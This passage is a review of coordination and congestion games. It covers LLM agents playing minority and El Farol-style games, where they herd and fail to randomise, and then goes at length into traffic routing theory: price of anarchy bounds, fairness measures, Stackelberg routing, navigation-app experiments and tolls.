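Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 language models play single-round games against copies of themselves and told each model that its opponent was a copy. A score of 0 meant the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 the best possible joint outcome and −1 the worst. In games that reward different choices, several small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored below −0.5. But Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which their makers host, scored above 0 in nearly all the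 two-player games. Sinishaw and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from the models' ability or from how the companies run them.

The games with four to six agents also left out the two hosted models because of the cost. The best two open-weight models did well in a congestion game with two options but fell slightly below equilibrium with three. It is still unknown whether the stronger models' success with one opponent would carry over to games with more opponents.

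### When the best model is common

A stronger model might outperform a weaker one but lose its edge once many competitors use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this in the minority game, in which the players on the less popular side win. They mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model, with the smaller Flash-Lite in groups of 11. The agents saw which side had won in the last three rounds, along with their own choices and results.

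Chong and colleagues first worked out what to expect. Suppose that the weaker agents lean towards one side with probability 1/2 + ε, and that each stronger agent spots the lean and takes the other side with probability q. While there are few stronger agents, they end up in the minority and win. Once their share passes a threshold, they outweigh the weaker agents and become the majority themselves. The two pulls balance when the stronger agents' share is

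f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Here f* is a share of the agents, unrelated to the utilisation fraction. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from runs with zero or one Pro agent. With these values, a Pro agent's effect is about six times as strong as a Flash-Lite agent's, so one Pro agent cancels out six Flash-Lite agents and the threshold is about one in seven, or 0.14.

Beyond the threshold, the stronger agents herd onto one side and lose if they all follow the same rule. They would keep a smaller edge if they could divide themselves between the sides. The table gives Pro's average score per round minus Flash-Lite's, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1.

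| Pro agents out of 11 | Measured | If they herd | If they divide up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The measurements follow the herding prediction closely. Pro's advantage over Flash-Lite disappears when Pro's share of the group is about 0.13, compared with the predicted 0.14, and at a share of 0.55 Pro does clearly worse than Flash-Lite. Groups of 11 Pro agents lost an average of 0.40 a round, while groups of 11 Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26. Players who toss coins lose about 0.25, so the all-Pro group did worse than chance even though Pro is the stronger model.

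This was a small pilot with one pair of models and one to three runs per setting, so the predicted threshold could lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25, or from less than one Pro agent to nearly three in a group of 11. The lone Pro agent's edge of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it may not exist. The reversal is better supported, but it would happen whether or not Pro was reading the others' behaviour, because six agents who tend to vote together are usually the majority whichever side they pick.

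Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number, but this didn't restore Pro's advantage. The Pro agents became less alike in two of the three settings with more than one Pro agent, but few choices seem to have depended on the number. Even agents that used the number properly would need to randomise more as their share grew. Near a share of 1, they would have to ignore the model almost completely and would gain almost nothing from it.

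### Scarcity, learning and groups

If identical agents crowd a resource, using different models and letting them learn might spread them out. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether this works depends on how scarce the places are. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. If too many tried, it overloaded and those who had stayed away won the round.

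The agents ran small, old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next digit in a string of digits giving recent attendance, without reasoning about the game. A separate program turned the prediction into a probability of going, and a setting for each agent determined how strongly it followed the prediction or did the opposite. In some versions the agents adjusted this setting as they learned, and in the most elaborate one they also formed groups with similar settings.

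When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, agents that tossed a coin weighted to match the capacity had the lowest overload. Identical agents that learned had the highest, because all seven could end up moving together, and diverse agents that learned fell in between. When there was room for more than about half, the diverse learners did best, with overload close to zero. With 15 agents, forming groups cut overload by about 12 percentage points when there was room for six and raised it by about 9 when there was room for ten. Groups of three limit how many agents move together, which helps when places are scarce, but they can also prevent the agents from filling a larger resource.

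Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give the cars identical, cheap software. This goes beyond the evidence. The results for "identical" agents in that comparison were calculated by assuming that each agent tosses a coin with exactly the right probability. Somebody who knew both the capacity and the number of agents would have to set that probability. Identical language models left to themselves may behave differently, as Haiku did with the servers.

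Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested larger models in the same kind of game, this time telling them the capacity and the number of players. Across 43 runs with three or four agents, the models mostly did worse than chance. With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent decided by coin toss, three or more would use the system 31.25% of the time.

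The comparison between large and small models is weak because the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how much randomness the researchers added. Mori and Johnson report no significance test for the gap, and the models are now old. The personalities mattered at least as much as size. When there was room for one agent, groups of three optimists exceeded the capacity in 89% of rounds and groups of cautious agents in 25%. Three agents who each went independently with a probability of one third, to match the capacity, would exceed it in about 26%. The agents who rarely tried also went long periods without a place, and their longest streaks averaged 73 rounds. So these agents failed to spread out even though they knew the capacity, and some went without a place more often than others.

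Letting agents talk to each other is another possible remedy. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 copies of GPT-4o walked around a grid with a bar in the middle and sent messages to their neighbours. The number in the bar settled slightly above 12, the point at which it counted as crowded. One agent began leaving when the bar was full to make room for others, although its prompt didn't ask it to. The copies started with no memories and came to differ through where they stood and whom they met. But the prompt gave them no goal, so the result is weak evidence of how well agents can share places when they try.

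### What a coordinator would add

None of these experiments includes a coordinator, but its value can be calculated for the case where its information is correct. That value depends on how the agents would otherwise choose. In the final round with the servers, agents with a coordinator would finish eight jobs, compared with six if they all choose A and 7.40 if they randomise well. On the two roads, a coordinator would cut the average trip from 95 minutes to 60, but tossing coins would already cut it to 60.8, because chance variations matter little when 50 drivers share two roads. They matter more in KPR, where each restaurant has only one plate and random choice wastes more than a third of the food. So in the games that researchers have given to AI agents, the agents could get most of the benefit of a coordinator by randomising, but these models seldom do that properly on their own.

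Ezaki and colleagues propose a server trial that has not yet been run. An AI coordinator would see all the waiting jobs, assign them one at a time and track the remaining capacity. For comparison, a simple scheduling program would do the same task with the same information. Both would have to rely on outdated reports, and the delay could matter as much as the assignment itself. In the last round, a coordinator that trusted the outdated report would send two jobs to B, hold back the other seven and finish two. A coordinator that also sent those seven to A would finish eight, and it would risk nothing because the seven would otherwise go unfinished.

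## What central routing gains on roads, and who pays for it

The two roads in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment were identical, so an even split was best for all the drivers and nobody wanted to leave it. A coordinator could only have helped them reach it. When roads differ, drivers can reach an equilibrium without making any mistakes and still spend longer travelling than they need to. This happens because a road, unlike a KPR restaurant with its single meal, always has room for one more car, and each extra car slows the others a little.

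John Wardrop described two patterns of traffic in 1952. In a user equilibrium, no driver can save time by changing route, so all the routes used between the same two points take equally long. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game with so many drivers that one driver makes no noticeable difference. In the system optimum, the total travel time of all drivers is as low as possible. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (Morandi, 2021) surveys attempts to combine the two.

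The price of anarchy is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. If there are several equilibria, the ratio uses the worst one. A value of 1 means a coordinator can't save any time. At 1.5, drivers in total spend 50% longer on the road than they would at the optimum.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A slow road always takes one hour. A fast road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes almost no time when nearly empty and an hour when everybody is on it.

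The fast road never takes more than an hour, so everyone takes it, and everyone needs an hour. If half of them took the slow road, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

Drivers miss this saving because they consider only their own time. A driver who joins the fast road spends x hours on it and delays the drivers already there by x hours in total. This adds 2x hours, so total travel time is lowest when 2x equals the slow road's one hour, at x = 1/2. But each driver compares x with 1, so none leaves the fast road.

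### The worst case

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that Pigou's example is as bad as it gets when there are many small drivers and delays are linear, meaning that a road with traffic x takes a + bx. However large the network, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses later gave a shorter proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that travel times stayed as they are in equilibrium while everyone moved to their route in the optimum. The total could not fall, because every driver is already on a fastest route.
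2. In reality, some roads speed up as drivers leave them. If a road's traffic falls from x to y, the y remaining drivers save b(x − y)y between them.
3. This saving is largest when y is half of x, where it equals bx²/4. That is at most a quarter of the total time that drivers spent on the road in equilibrium, which was x(a + bx).
4. The optimum therefore saves at most a quarter of the equilibrium total, so the ratio is at most 1/(3/4) = 4/3.

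The limit is higher with a finite number of drivers, each of whom noticeably slows a road. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* (2005) that it is exactly 5/2 for linear delays. Three drivers and six stretches of road are enough to reach it. Each stretch takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, and each driver can choose between two routes:

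| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, B2, B3 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A3, B1, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, B1, B2 |

If all three drivers take the long route, each A stretch has one car and each B stretch has two, so every trip takes 1 + 2 + 2 = five minutes. Driver 1 gains nothing by switching to the short route, because A1 would then have two cars and B1 three, and the trip would still take five minutes. So this is an equilibrium, although each trip would take only two minutes if all three took the short route.

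The proof is similar to the one for small drivers. A driver who switches to their route in the optimum meets the x cars already on each stretch and adds one more. The y drivers who would use a stretch in the optimum therefore face a total of at most y(x + 1) minutes there. When x and y are whole numbers, this never exceeds (5y² + x²)/3. Adding up all the stretches shows that the equilibrium total is at most 5/3 of the optimal total plus 1/3 of itself, so it is at most 5/2 of the optimal total.

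The two examples need different remedies. Telling the three drivers once to take the short route would be enough, because they are also in equilibrium when they all take it. A driver who left it would need six minutes. Pigou's drivers have only one equilibrium, so they would return to the fast road once the coordinator stopped directing them.

According to Morandi, the most widely used formula for delays on real roads comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads, and it makes the delay grow with the fourth power of traffic rather than linearly. If Pigou's fast road takes x⁴ hours, everyone still travels for an hour at equilibrium. The optimum puts 67% of the drivers on the fast road, which then takes 12 minutes, and the average falls to 28 minutes. The ratio of the equilibrium average to the optimal one is 2.15, the worst possible for delays of this kind. The ratio grows without limit as the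 power increases. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, adds that it can also be arbitrarily large when a road's travel time rises towards infinity as the road fills up.

### Games without an upper limit

Radio channels can be much worse than roads. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026) studies devices that only sometimes have a message to send and lose it in a collision, as in slotted ALOHA.

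In one example, N devices each have a message half the time. One channel is worth 1 and the other 4^(−N). Every device chooses the good channel, because even a tiny chance of getting through there is worth more than the other channel. With ten devices, a message gets through only about 1% of the time, and otherwise the channel is silent or the messages collide. A single device with the good channel to itself would get a message through half the time, so the price of anarchy is at least 51 with ten devices and more than 26,000 with twenty. No better equilibrium exists, so announcing a better arrangement wouldn't help.

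The loss has no limit because a newcomer can destroy everyone else's message for a tiny gain. On a road with linear delays, an extra driver slows the others, but they all still arrive. KPR with the standard rule falls between these two cases, because a crowded restaurant still serves one customer. In any pure equilibrium of the one-day game, the agents get at least half the total value of the meals. No empty restaurant can be worth more than any agent's expected payoff, or that agent would move there. There are also fewer empty restaurants than agents, so the wasted meals are worth at most as much as the meals the agents eat.

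Arroues-Paykin and colleagues also give an upper limit on the price of anarchy for channels that are similar in value and not overloaded. The limit is about 1.02 if all channels are equally good, about one device per channel is active on average, and no device is active more than 1% of the time. It rises to about 1.23 if devices are active up to 10% of the time.

Even when the price of anarchy is large, a coordinator may not be able to capture the gain, because the best assignment can be hard to find. When devices differ in how often they are active, finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A simple method that places the most active devices first, each where it adds most, is guaranteed to achieve only about 61% of the best possible value. For roads, however, computers can find the system optimum efficiently.

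### The drivers on the slow road

In Pigou's example, nobody loses when a coordinator assigns the routes, because the drivers sent to the slow road still take an hour. If that road took an hour and a half, they would be worse off.

In equilibrium, everyone still takes the fast road and needs an hour. Total travel time is lowest when 2x = 1.5, so the coordinator sends a quarter of the drivers to the slow road. The other three quarters now need 45 minutes, and the average falls from 1 hour to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.9375 hours, or about 56 minutes. But each driver on the slow road needs 90 minutes, 30 minutes (50%) more than before, so that each of the others can save 15.

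A coordinator can avoid this by rotating the drivers. If each driver takes the slow road every fourth day, the trip takes 45 minutes on three days and 90 on the fourth. Everyone then averages 56.25 minutes, less than the 60 they needed in equilibrium, and the traffic is optimal every day.

Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, extend this to whole cities. They prove that there is always a rotation that gives everyone making the same trip the same average time. In one example, 18 drivers share three routes: four need 15 minutes, six need 14 and eight need 9, for an average of 12. A simple rotation takes 18 days to give every driver that average. A faster one splits the drivers into two groups. Eight can alternate between the 15-minute and 9-minute routes, which also average 12, and reach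 the average in two days. The other ten can share the remaining places in a five-day cycle.

Cycles can be much longer in a real city. In a model of Barcelona with 2,078 pairs of starting points and destinations, half the cycles lasted 11 days or less, but 5% lasted more than 90 days and the longest lasted 777. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler rule, which each day gives the fastest routes to the drivers who have lost most so far. This rule doesn't always make the averages exactly equal, but their measure of inequity fell to about 16% of its first-day level after five days and 6% after ten.

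Rotation can only even out travel times among people making the same trip. At Barcelona's system optimum, 17.5% of origin-destination pairs have a longer average trip than in equilibrium, because the coordinator slows those drivers down to help traffic elsewhere. They lose time on average even if they take turns. Hoffmann and colleagues propose finding the best traffic pattern in which no trip gets longer on average, but they leave the calculation to future work because it is mathematically difficult.

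Another weakness is that drivers gain by leaving the rotation. In the two-road example, if one driver leaves, the others go on rotating and the fast road still takes 45 minutes. The driver who left can use it every day, saving 11 minutes a day on average, whereas an agent who leaves its place in KPR risks going hungry. Hoffmann and colleagues call the rotation stable because drivers who stay do better than in the old equilibrium, but one driver leaving doesn't bring that equilibrium back. They treat penalties as optional, and expulsion from the scheme, one penalty they mention, would not hurt the driver unless the coordinator could also keep the driver off the fast road.

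### Measuring unfairness

Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, compare three ways of putting a number on the burden. All of them apply to people travelling between the same two points, and 1 means that nobody has a longer trip than the traveller chosen for comparison:

- Loaded unfairness divides the time on the slowest route in use by the time on the fastest.
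- User-equilibrium unfairness divides the time on the slowest route in use by the time that everyone needed in equilibrium.
- Average unfairness, their own measure, divides the average time by the time on the fastest route in use.

The table applies them to the system optimum on two roads. The fast road takes x hours, and only the slow road's time changes from row to row.

| Slow road | Equilibrium time | Average at the optimum | Drivers on the slow road | Loaded | User-equilibrium | Average |
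|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 h | 0.5 h | 0.4375 h | 75% | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1 h | 1 h | 0.75 h | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 h | 1 h | 0.9375 h | 25% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 h | 1 h | 0.9975 h | 5% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.05 |

Loaded unfairness is 2 in every row, although no driver is worse off in the first two rows and some are much worse off in the last two. Average unfairness is lowest in the last row, where the coordinator makes one driver in twenty travel almost twice as long as before to save the others three minutes each. User-equilibrium unfairness compares each driver's travel time with their own travel time before the coordinator intervened, so it shows most clearly who is worse off.

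Su and colleagues object to loaded unfairness because a single very slow route can determine the result, however few people use it. Their average can instead hide a small group that does very badly, but it suits arrangements in which drivers draw lots or take turns, because each driver can then expect the average.

All three measures have the same upper limit at the system optimum, which depends on how steeply delays rise. A road's steepness is the total travel time one more driver adds, including the delay to others, divided by that driver's own travel time. If a road takes x hours when it carries x units of traffic, its steepness is 2x/x = 2, and if it takes xⁿ hours, its steepness is n + 1. At the optimum, the added time is the same on every route in use for a given trip, because otherwise the coordinator could save time by moving someone. A driver's own time is at most the added time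 and at least the added time divided by the steepness. So nobody can travel more than twice as long as someone else making the same trip if delays are linear, or more than five times as long if delays grow with the fourth power of traffic.

Actual differences are smaller. In the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the fourth power applies only to the delay that traffic adds to the time on an empty road. The steepness is therefore about 1.5 at a road's rated capacity, and about 3.8 even at twice that capacity. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, cite earlier work showing that some travellers in real networks may need nearly twice as long as others on the same trip. In the Barcelona model, the gap between the fastest and slowest routes was less than a minute for 80% of trips and never reached ten minutes.

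### Setting a limit on unfairness

Instead of rotating drivers, a coordinator can look for the pattern with the lowest total time among those that keep unfairness below a chosen limit. The table shows the results for the two roads when the limit applies to loaded unfairness.

| Limit on loaded unfairness | Average time, slow road 1 h | Average time, slow road 1.5 h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 h | 1 h |
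| 1.25 | 0.84 h | 1 h |
| 1.5 | 0.78 h | 1 h |
| 1.75 | 0.76 h | 0.95 h |
| 2 | 0.75 h | 0.94 h |

When the slow road takes one hour, the coordinator can achieve almost 90% of the possible saving with a limit of 1.5. When the slow road takes an hour and a half, the same limit rules out any saving. As soon as anyone leaves the fast road, it takes less than an hour, so the drivers who left would need more than 1.5 times as long as those who stayed.

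Su and colleagues use this second case to argue for limiting average unfairness instead. With a limit of 1.5 on the average, the coordinator can choose the full system optimum, where average unfairness is 1.25. They also prove that a limit on average unfairness never leads to a longer total time than the same limit on loaded unfairness. On benchmark models of four real road networks, the total time was shorter in every case but one. But average unfairness is always lower than loaded unfairness unless both are 1, so the same number is a looser limit, and these results don't show that average unfairness is a better measure. In the example, the coordinator saves time only by allowing a quarter of the drivers to travel twice as long as the rest.

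Finding the best pattern under such a limit is hard in a large network, so Jalota and colleagues approximate it by calculating where drivers would go if each counted their own time plus a fraction α of the delay they cause others. The result is the equilibrium when α = 0 and the system optimum when α = 1. If delays grow with the mth power of traffic, loaded unfairness is at most 1 + αm. On Pigou's roads, α = 0.5 gives exactly the pattern in the table for a limit of 1.5. Tolls could give real drivers a reason to choose routes this way.

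In tests on models of six real road networks, with α varied in steps of 0.01, the method could halve unfairness while adding at most 2% to total travel time.

### What researchers have measured in real cities

Estimates of the price of anarchy in real cities vary widely, and the methods account for much of the difference. Youn and colleagues (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the main roads of Boston, London and New York. For Boston, they calculated the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common at many volumes. Hoffmann and colleagues cite this work for a loss of up to 30%, but that is the highest figure over a range of traffic volumes, and a city may seldom have the volume that produces it.

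Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in a paper also called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 stretches of road in Eastern Massachusetts. From these they estimated how many cars were on each highway, where the drivers were going and how quickly delays grew with traffic, and then calculated the optimum. For the evening rush hours of April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5, and on some days it exceeded 2.2 in one of the smaller networks. A coordinator who eliminated the average loss would cut travel time by about a third.

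That figure is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues' largest network has 74 junctions and 258 road segments, the same numbers as the Massachusetts benchmark used by Jalota and colleagues, who describe the price of anarchy in all their networks as quite low. Hoffmann and colleagues report values between 1.01 and 1.04 for five networks, one of them Eastern Massachusetts. A likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues divided the travel time of observed traffic, not of a calculated equilibrium, by the optimum. Their ratio therefore includes measurement errors and the time drivers lose by choosing badly. Better information could recover some of that lost time without a coordinator.

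*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) compared the recorded times of students' trips to school in Singapore with the fastest times that Google's directions service reported. For students who went by car, the ratio of recorded to fastest time was 1.94 using light-traffic times and 1.40 using heavy-traffic times. The higher figure can't represent what a coordinator would achieve, because no choice of routes could give everyone light traffic at rush hour. The lower figure is based on the best route for each trip through existing traffic, so it would be 1 if every driver already took that route, however much time a coordinator could save by changing the traffic itself.

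In calculated equilibria, the loss is usually a few percent, far below the worst case for the standard formula, a price of anarchy of 2.15. One reason is that the worst case needs a particular amount of traffic. On Pigou's roads, halving the number of drivers removes the loss, because the optimum would then put everyone on the fast road too. With twice the original number of drivers the price of anarchy is 1.14, and with five times the original number it is 1.05. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) found the same pattern in a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The price of anarchy was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rose above 1, and then fell back towards 1.

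In light traffic, drivers hardly delay one another, so each driver's fastest route is also best for everyone. In very heavy traffic, the travel time on an empty road hardly matters compared with the delay. If delays on all roads grow with the same power of traffic, the time a trip adds for everyone, including the driver, is then the same multiple of the driver's own time on every road, so the fastest route also adds the least time overall. This isn't true of every network. The paper constructs one with three roads where the ratio stays above 1 at all volumes.

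Pigou's example also exaggerates how much routes differ. Its fast road takes no time when empty, so the slow road is infinitely slower. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) shows that a realistic restriction on the routes drivers consider excludes networks like Pigou's, which makes lower limits on the price of anarchy possible. If the fast road takes 30 minutes when empty and an hour when everyone uses it, the price of anarchy on the two roads falls from 1.33 to 1.14.

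In the Barcelona model, moving from equilibrium to the optimum saves 3% of travel time, or 670 hours a day across the city. That is a much smaller share than a coordinator can gain in KPR. Jalota and colleagues needed at most 2% extra travel time to halve unfairness, but where the whole gain is between 1% and 4%, an extra 2% could cancel half of it or more.

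## How much control a coordinator needs

The 3% saving in the Barcelona model assumes that a coordinator picks every driver's route. Cities don't have that power, but they can direct some vehicles, advise drivers, or charge for the crowded road. Pigou's example gives a rough idea of how much of the gain remains under these weaker forms of control. It has two roads, one that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. Full control cuts the average trip there from an hour to 45 minutes.

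### Directing part of the traffic

Suppose a coordinator controls only a share α of the vehicles, perhaps a fleet of delivery vans, and the other drivers then choose their quickest routes. Traffic researchers call this Stackelberg routing, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals respond. In *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, Swamy treats Stackelberg routing and tolls as the two main remedies for selfish routing.

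Sending the vans down the fast road doesn't shorten the average trip, because everyone else already takes it. If the vans make up a share α of the traffic and all take the slow road, the remaining 1 − α of the traffic takes 1 − α hours on the fast road, so the average trip takes α + (1 − α)² hours. A fleet that makes up a tenth of the traffic cuts the average to 54.6 minutes, which achieves 36% of the possible saving. A quarter of the traffic achieves 75% of the saving, and half achieves all of it.

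Small groups achieve far less in KPR than on Pigou's roads. A dining club like those Harlalka and colleagues studied gets only about 2% of the possible gain when a fifth of the city belongs to it, while a fifth of the drivers on Pigou's roads could get 64%. The road coordinator knows the slow road is empty, but the club can't tell which restaurants the outsiders will leave free.

*Stackelberg Strategies for Atomic Congestion Games* describes two simple ways to route the controlled vehicles. Under "Largest Latency First", the coordinator works out the system optimum and assigns its vehicles to the slowest routes in that optimum first, as with the vans above. Under "Scale", the coordinator spreads its vehicles over all the routes in the same proportions as the optimum. On Pigou's roads, Scale sends half the vans to the fast road, where they would have gone anyway, so it reaches the optimum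 only if the coordinator controls everybody.

Tim Roughgarden proved that on parallel roads, meaning separate roads between the same two points, Largest Latency First keeps total travel time within 1/α times the optimum for any kind of delay, where α is the share of vehicles the coordinator controls. If delays are linear, the bound is 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3, the usual price of anarchy, with no control to 1 with full control. Finding the best use of the controlled vehicles is NP-hard even on parallel roads, so a simple rule with a guarantee is useful.

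Partial control can achieve nothing, even when the linear guarantee holds. Suppose the slow road always takes an hour, and the fast road takes an hour when three quarters of the drivers use it. Without a coordinator, three quarters take the fast road, the rest take the slow road, and everyone needs an hour. If a coordinator sends a quarter of the traffic to the slow road, nothing changes, because those vehicles replace drivers who would have gone there by choice. The optimum puts 37.5% of the drivers on the fast road and lowers the average to about 49 minutes, so the ratio of the coordinated average to the optimal one is 1.23, or 4/(3 + 1/4). The coordinator must control more than a quarter of the traffic to lower the average at all, and 62.5% to reach the optimum.

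The waste can be much larger when delays rise steeply. Suppose the fast road takes almost no time until nearly three quarters of the drivers are on it, then quickly slows to an hour. The same coordinator again changes nothing. Everyone needs an hour, while the optimal average is about 15 minutes, a ratio of 4, or 1/α.

The controlled drivers also get the worst routes, so a coordinator needs vehicles whose owners accept this. A firm that minimized only its own drivers' average time would still reduce the citywide average somewhat. Suppose it controls half the traffic on Pigou's roads. Its drivers' average is lowest when it sends half of them to the slow road, which cuts the fast road's time to 45 minutes. The citywide average falls to 48.75 minutes, which achieves 75% of the possible saving. But the firm's drivers average 52.5 minutes while everyone else takes 45, so each of its drivers would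 do better to leave the firm. A navigation app that tried to spread its users out would face the same problem.

### Advice that drivers can ignore

Google has tested a cautious version of this on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which Google's researchers published in *Nature Cities*. They picked about 100 regularly congested stretches of road in each of ten large US cities, then changed the Google Maps algorithm to penalize these stretches. If a trip would have used one of them, the app now preferred another route when it took about as long on similar kinds of road.

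The researchers used a switchback design, switching a whole city between the changed and the normal algorithm on alternate days for six months. If they had changed a random selection of trips instead, the drivers in the comparison group would have shared the roads with the diverted drivers and benefited from the lighter traffic, which would have hidden part of the effect.

Fewer than 2% of observed trips got a different recommendation. Speeds on the targeted stretches rose by a median of about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5% to 1%. The diverted drivers added traffic to other roads, so the speed change across all stretches that gained or lost traffic is more informative. Speeds on those stretches rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. A 0.35% increase saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip made entirely on such roads.

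The gain is small, but it came from very little control. The figures also reflect how drivers actually behaved, including those who ignored the advice.

Choosing routes with similar travel times gave drivers little reason to object, but it also kept the gain small. On Pigou's roads, both routes take an hour when everyone is on the fast one, so the first few drivers can move without losing time. As they leave, the fast road speeds up and the gap between the two travel times grows. If the app accepts detours that take up to 10% longer, it can move about 9% of the drivers, which achieves a third of the possible saving. If the slow road takes an hour and a half, it takes 50% longer from the start, and the app can't move anybody.

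Arora and Kreidieh don't say whether drivers knew about the experiment. The design didn't require them to know, because the app showed a route in the usual way on both kinds of day. Drivers were free to take another road, but those who assumed the app served only their own interests could not take its other aim into account. Drivers had little at stake when the travel times were similar. People living along the alternative routes also had something at stake, since in Atlanta the change moved traffic from a central highway to a larger number of roads around the edge of the region.

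### When some drivers refuse

A coordinator that asks for bigger detours must expect refusals. If it knows how often drivers refuse, it can compensate by asking more drivers to detour. Suppose the slow road takes 90 minutes, so the optimum puts a quarter of the drivers there. If only 40% of drivers follow advice to take it, the coordinator can recommend it to 62.5% of all drivers, and a quarter of the total will take it. Those who comply then need 90 minutes and those who refuse need 45, so drivers would probably learn to refuse over time.

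Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, tested a more elaborate version in a simulated grid of 16 junctions, with traffic between four of them. They used 200 days of simulated drivers' choices to train a program to predict who would follow which recommendation, and its accuracy was 86%. The coordinator then chose recommendations that brought the expected traffic as close as possible to the system optimum.

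| Scenario | Total travel time compared with perfect compliance |
|---|---|
| Coordinator knows each driver's chance of complying | +2.4% |
| Coordinator predicts it from past choices | +2.5% |
| Coordinator wrongly assumes that everyone complies | +2.7% |
| Drivers choose for themselves, without recommendations | +77% |

Partial compliance did little harm, and learning to predict it barely helped. Both results may depend heavily on the simulation's design. Bang and colleagues gave the drivers a built-in reluctance to leave the recommended route, so most of the coordinator's influence came from this assumption. The 77% is also far larger than the loss of a few percent that researchers usually calculate for real cities. Perhaps the drivers without recommendations all chose the same attractive roads and never settled into an equilibrium.

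Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks*, avoid refusals by recommending only routes that no user would gain by leaving, so the recommendations form a Nash equilibrium. The system draws each user's route at random with chosen probabilities and allows for the traffic of drivers who don't use the system. Its recommendations can prevent the sudden crowding that occurs when an app sends everybody down the same quick road. They can also steer drivers towards the better of two equilibria, as with the three drivers who were all taking the long route. When there is only one equilibrium, they can't improve on it. On Pigou's roads, for example, the system would have to send everyone down the fast road.

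Yang and colleagues also mention research in which the system distorts the traffic information that users see, so that their selfish choices help everyone. Drivers would still choose freely in a sense, but based on false information. On the roads with times of x and 1.5 hours, the app would have to overstate the fast road's time by 45 minutes to send a quarter of the drivers elsewhere, and those who took the fast road would notice the error when they arrived.

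Giving everyone good individual advice can also make traffic worse. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. Some vehicles followed routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, while the rest took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge. The team raised the share using these services from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and ran each setting ten times.

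Drivers spread over slightly more roads than before as the share following a service rose to between 25% and 50%, depending on the city and the service. Beyond that share, they concentrated on fewer roads. When everyone followed a service, the number of road segments in use fell by 12% to 14% in Florence, 10% to 14% in Rome and 4% to 7% in Milan.

Emissions in heavy traffic followed a less regular pattern. In Florence they were lowest when 70% to 80% of drivers used a service. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19% to 22% when all drivers used them. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps were lowest when 20% of drivers used it, and beyond a certain share they rose as much as 9% above the level with no users. A service designed to save fuel showed similar trends, since it also planned each trip separately.

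The simulated services based their routes on typical traffic and couldn't react to jams their own advice caused. Real services use live data, so the simulation may overstate the crowding. The pattern still resembles what happened when the AI agents all chose the same server. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation companies can't aim for the system optimum because they can't enforce or predict compliance. Google's experiment suggests that they can at least move in that direction.

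### Charging for the fast road

A toll gives every driver a reason to consider the delay they cause. On the roads with times of x and 1.5 hours, the optimum puts three quarters of the drivers on the fast road, where one more driver would delay the others by 0.75 hours in total. If the toll on the fast road is worth 0.75 hours of a driver's time, taking that road is like driving for x + 0.75 hours, compared with 1.5 on the slow road. These are equal at x = 0.75, so drivers reach the optimum by each choosing the road that is best for them.

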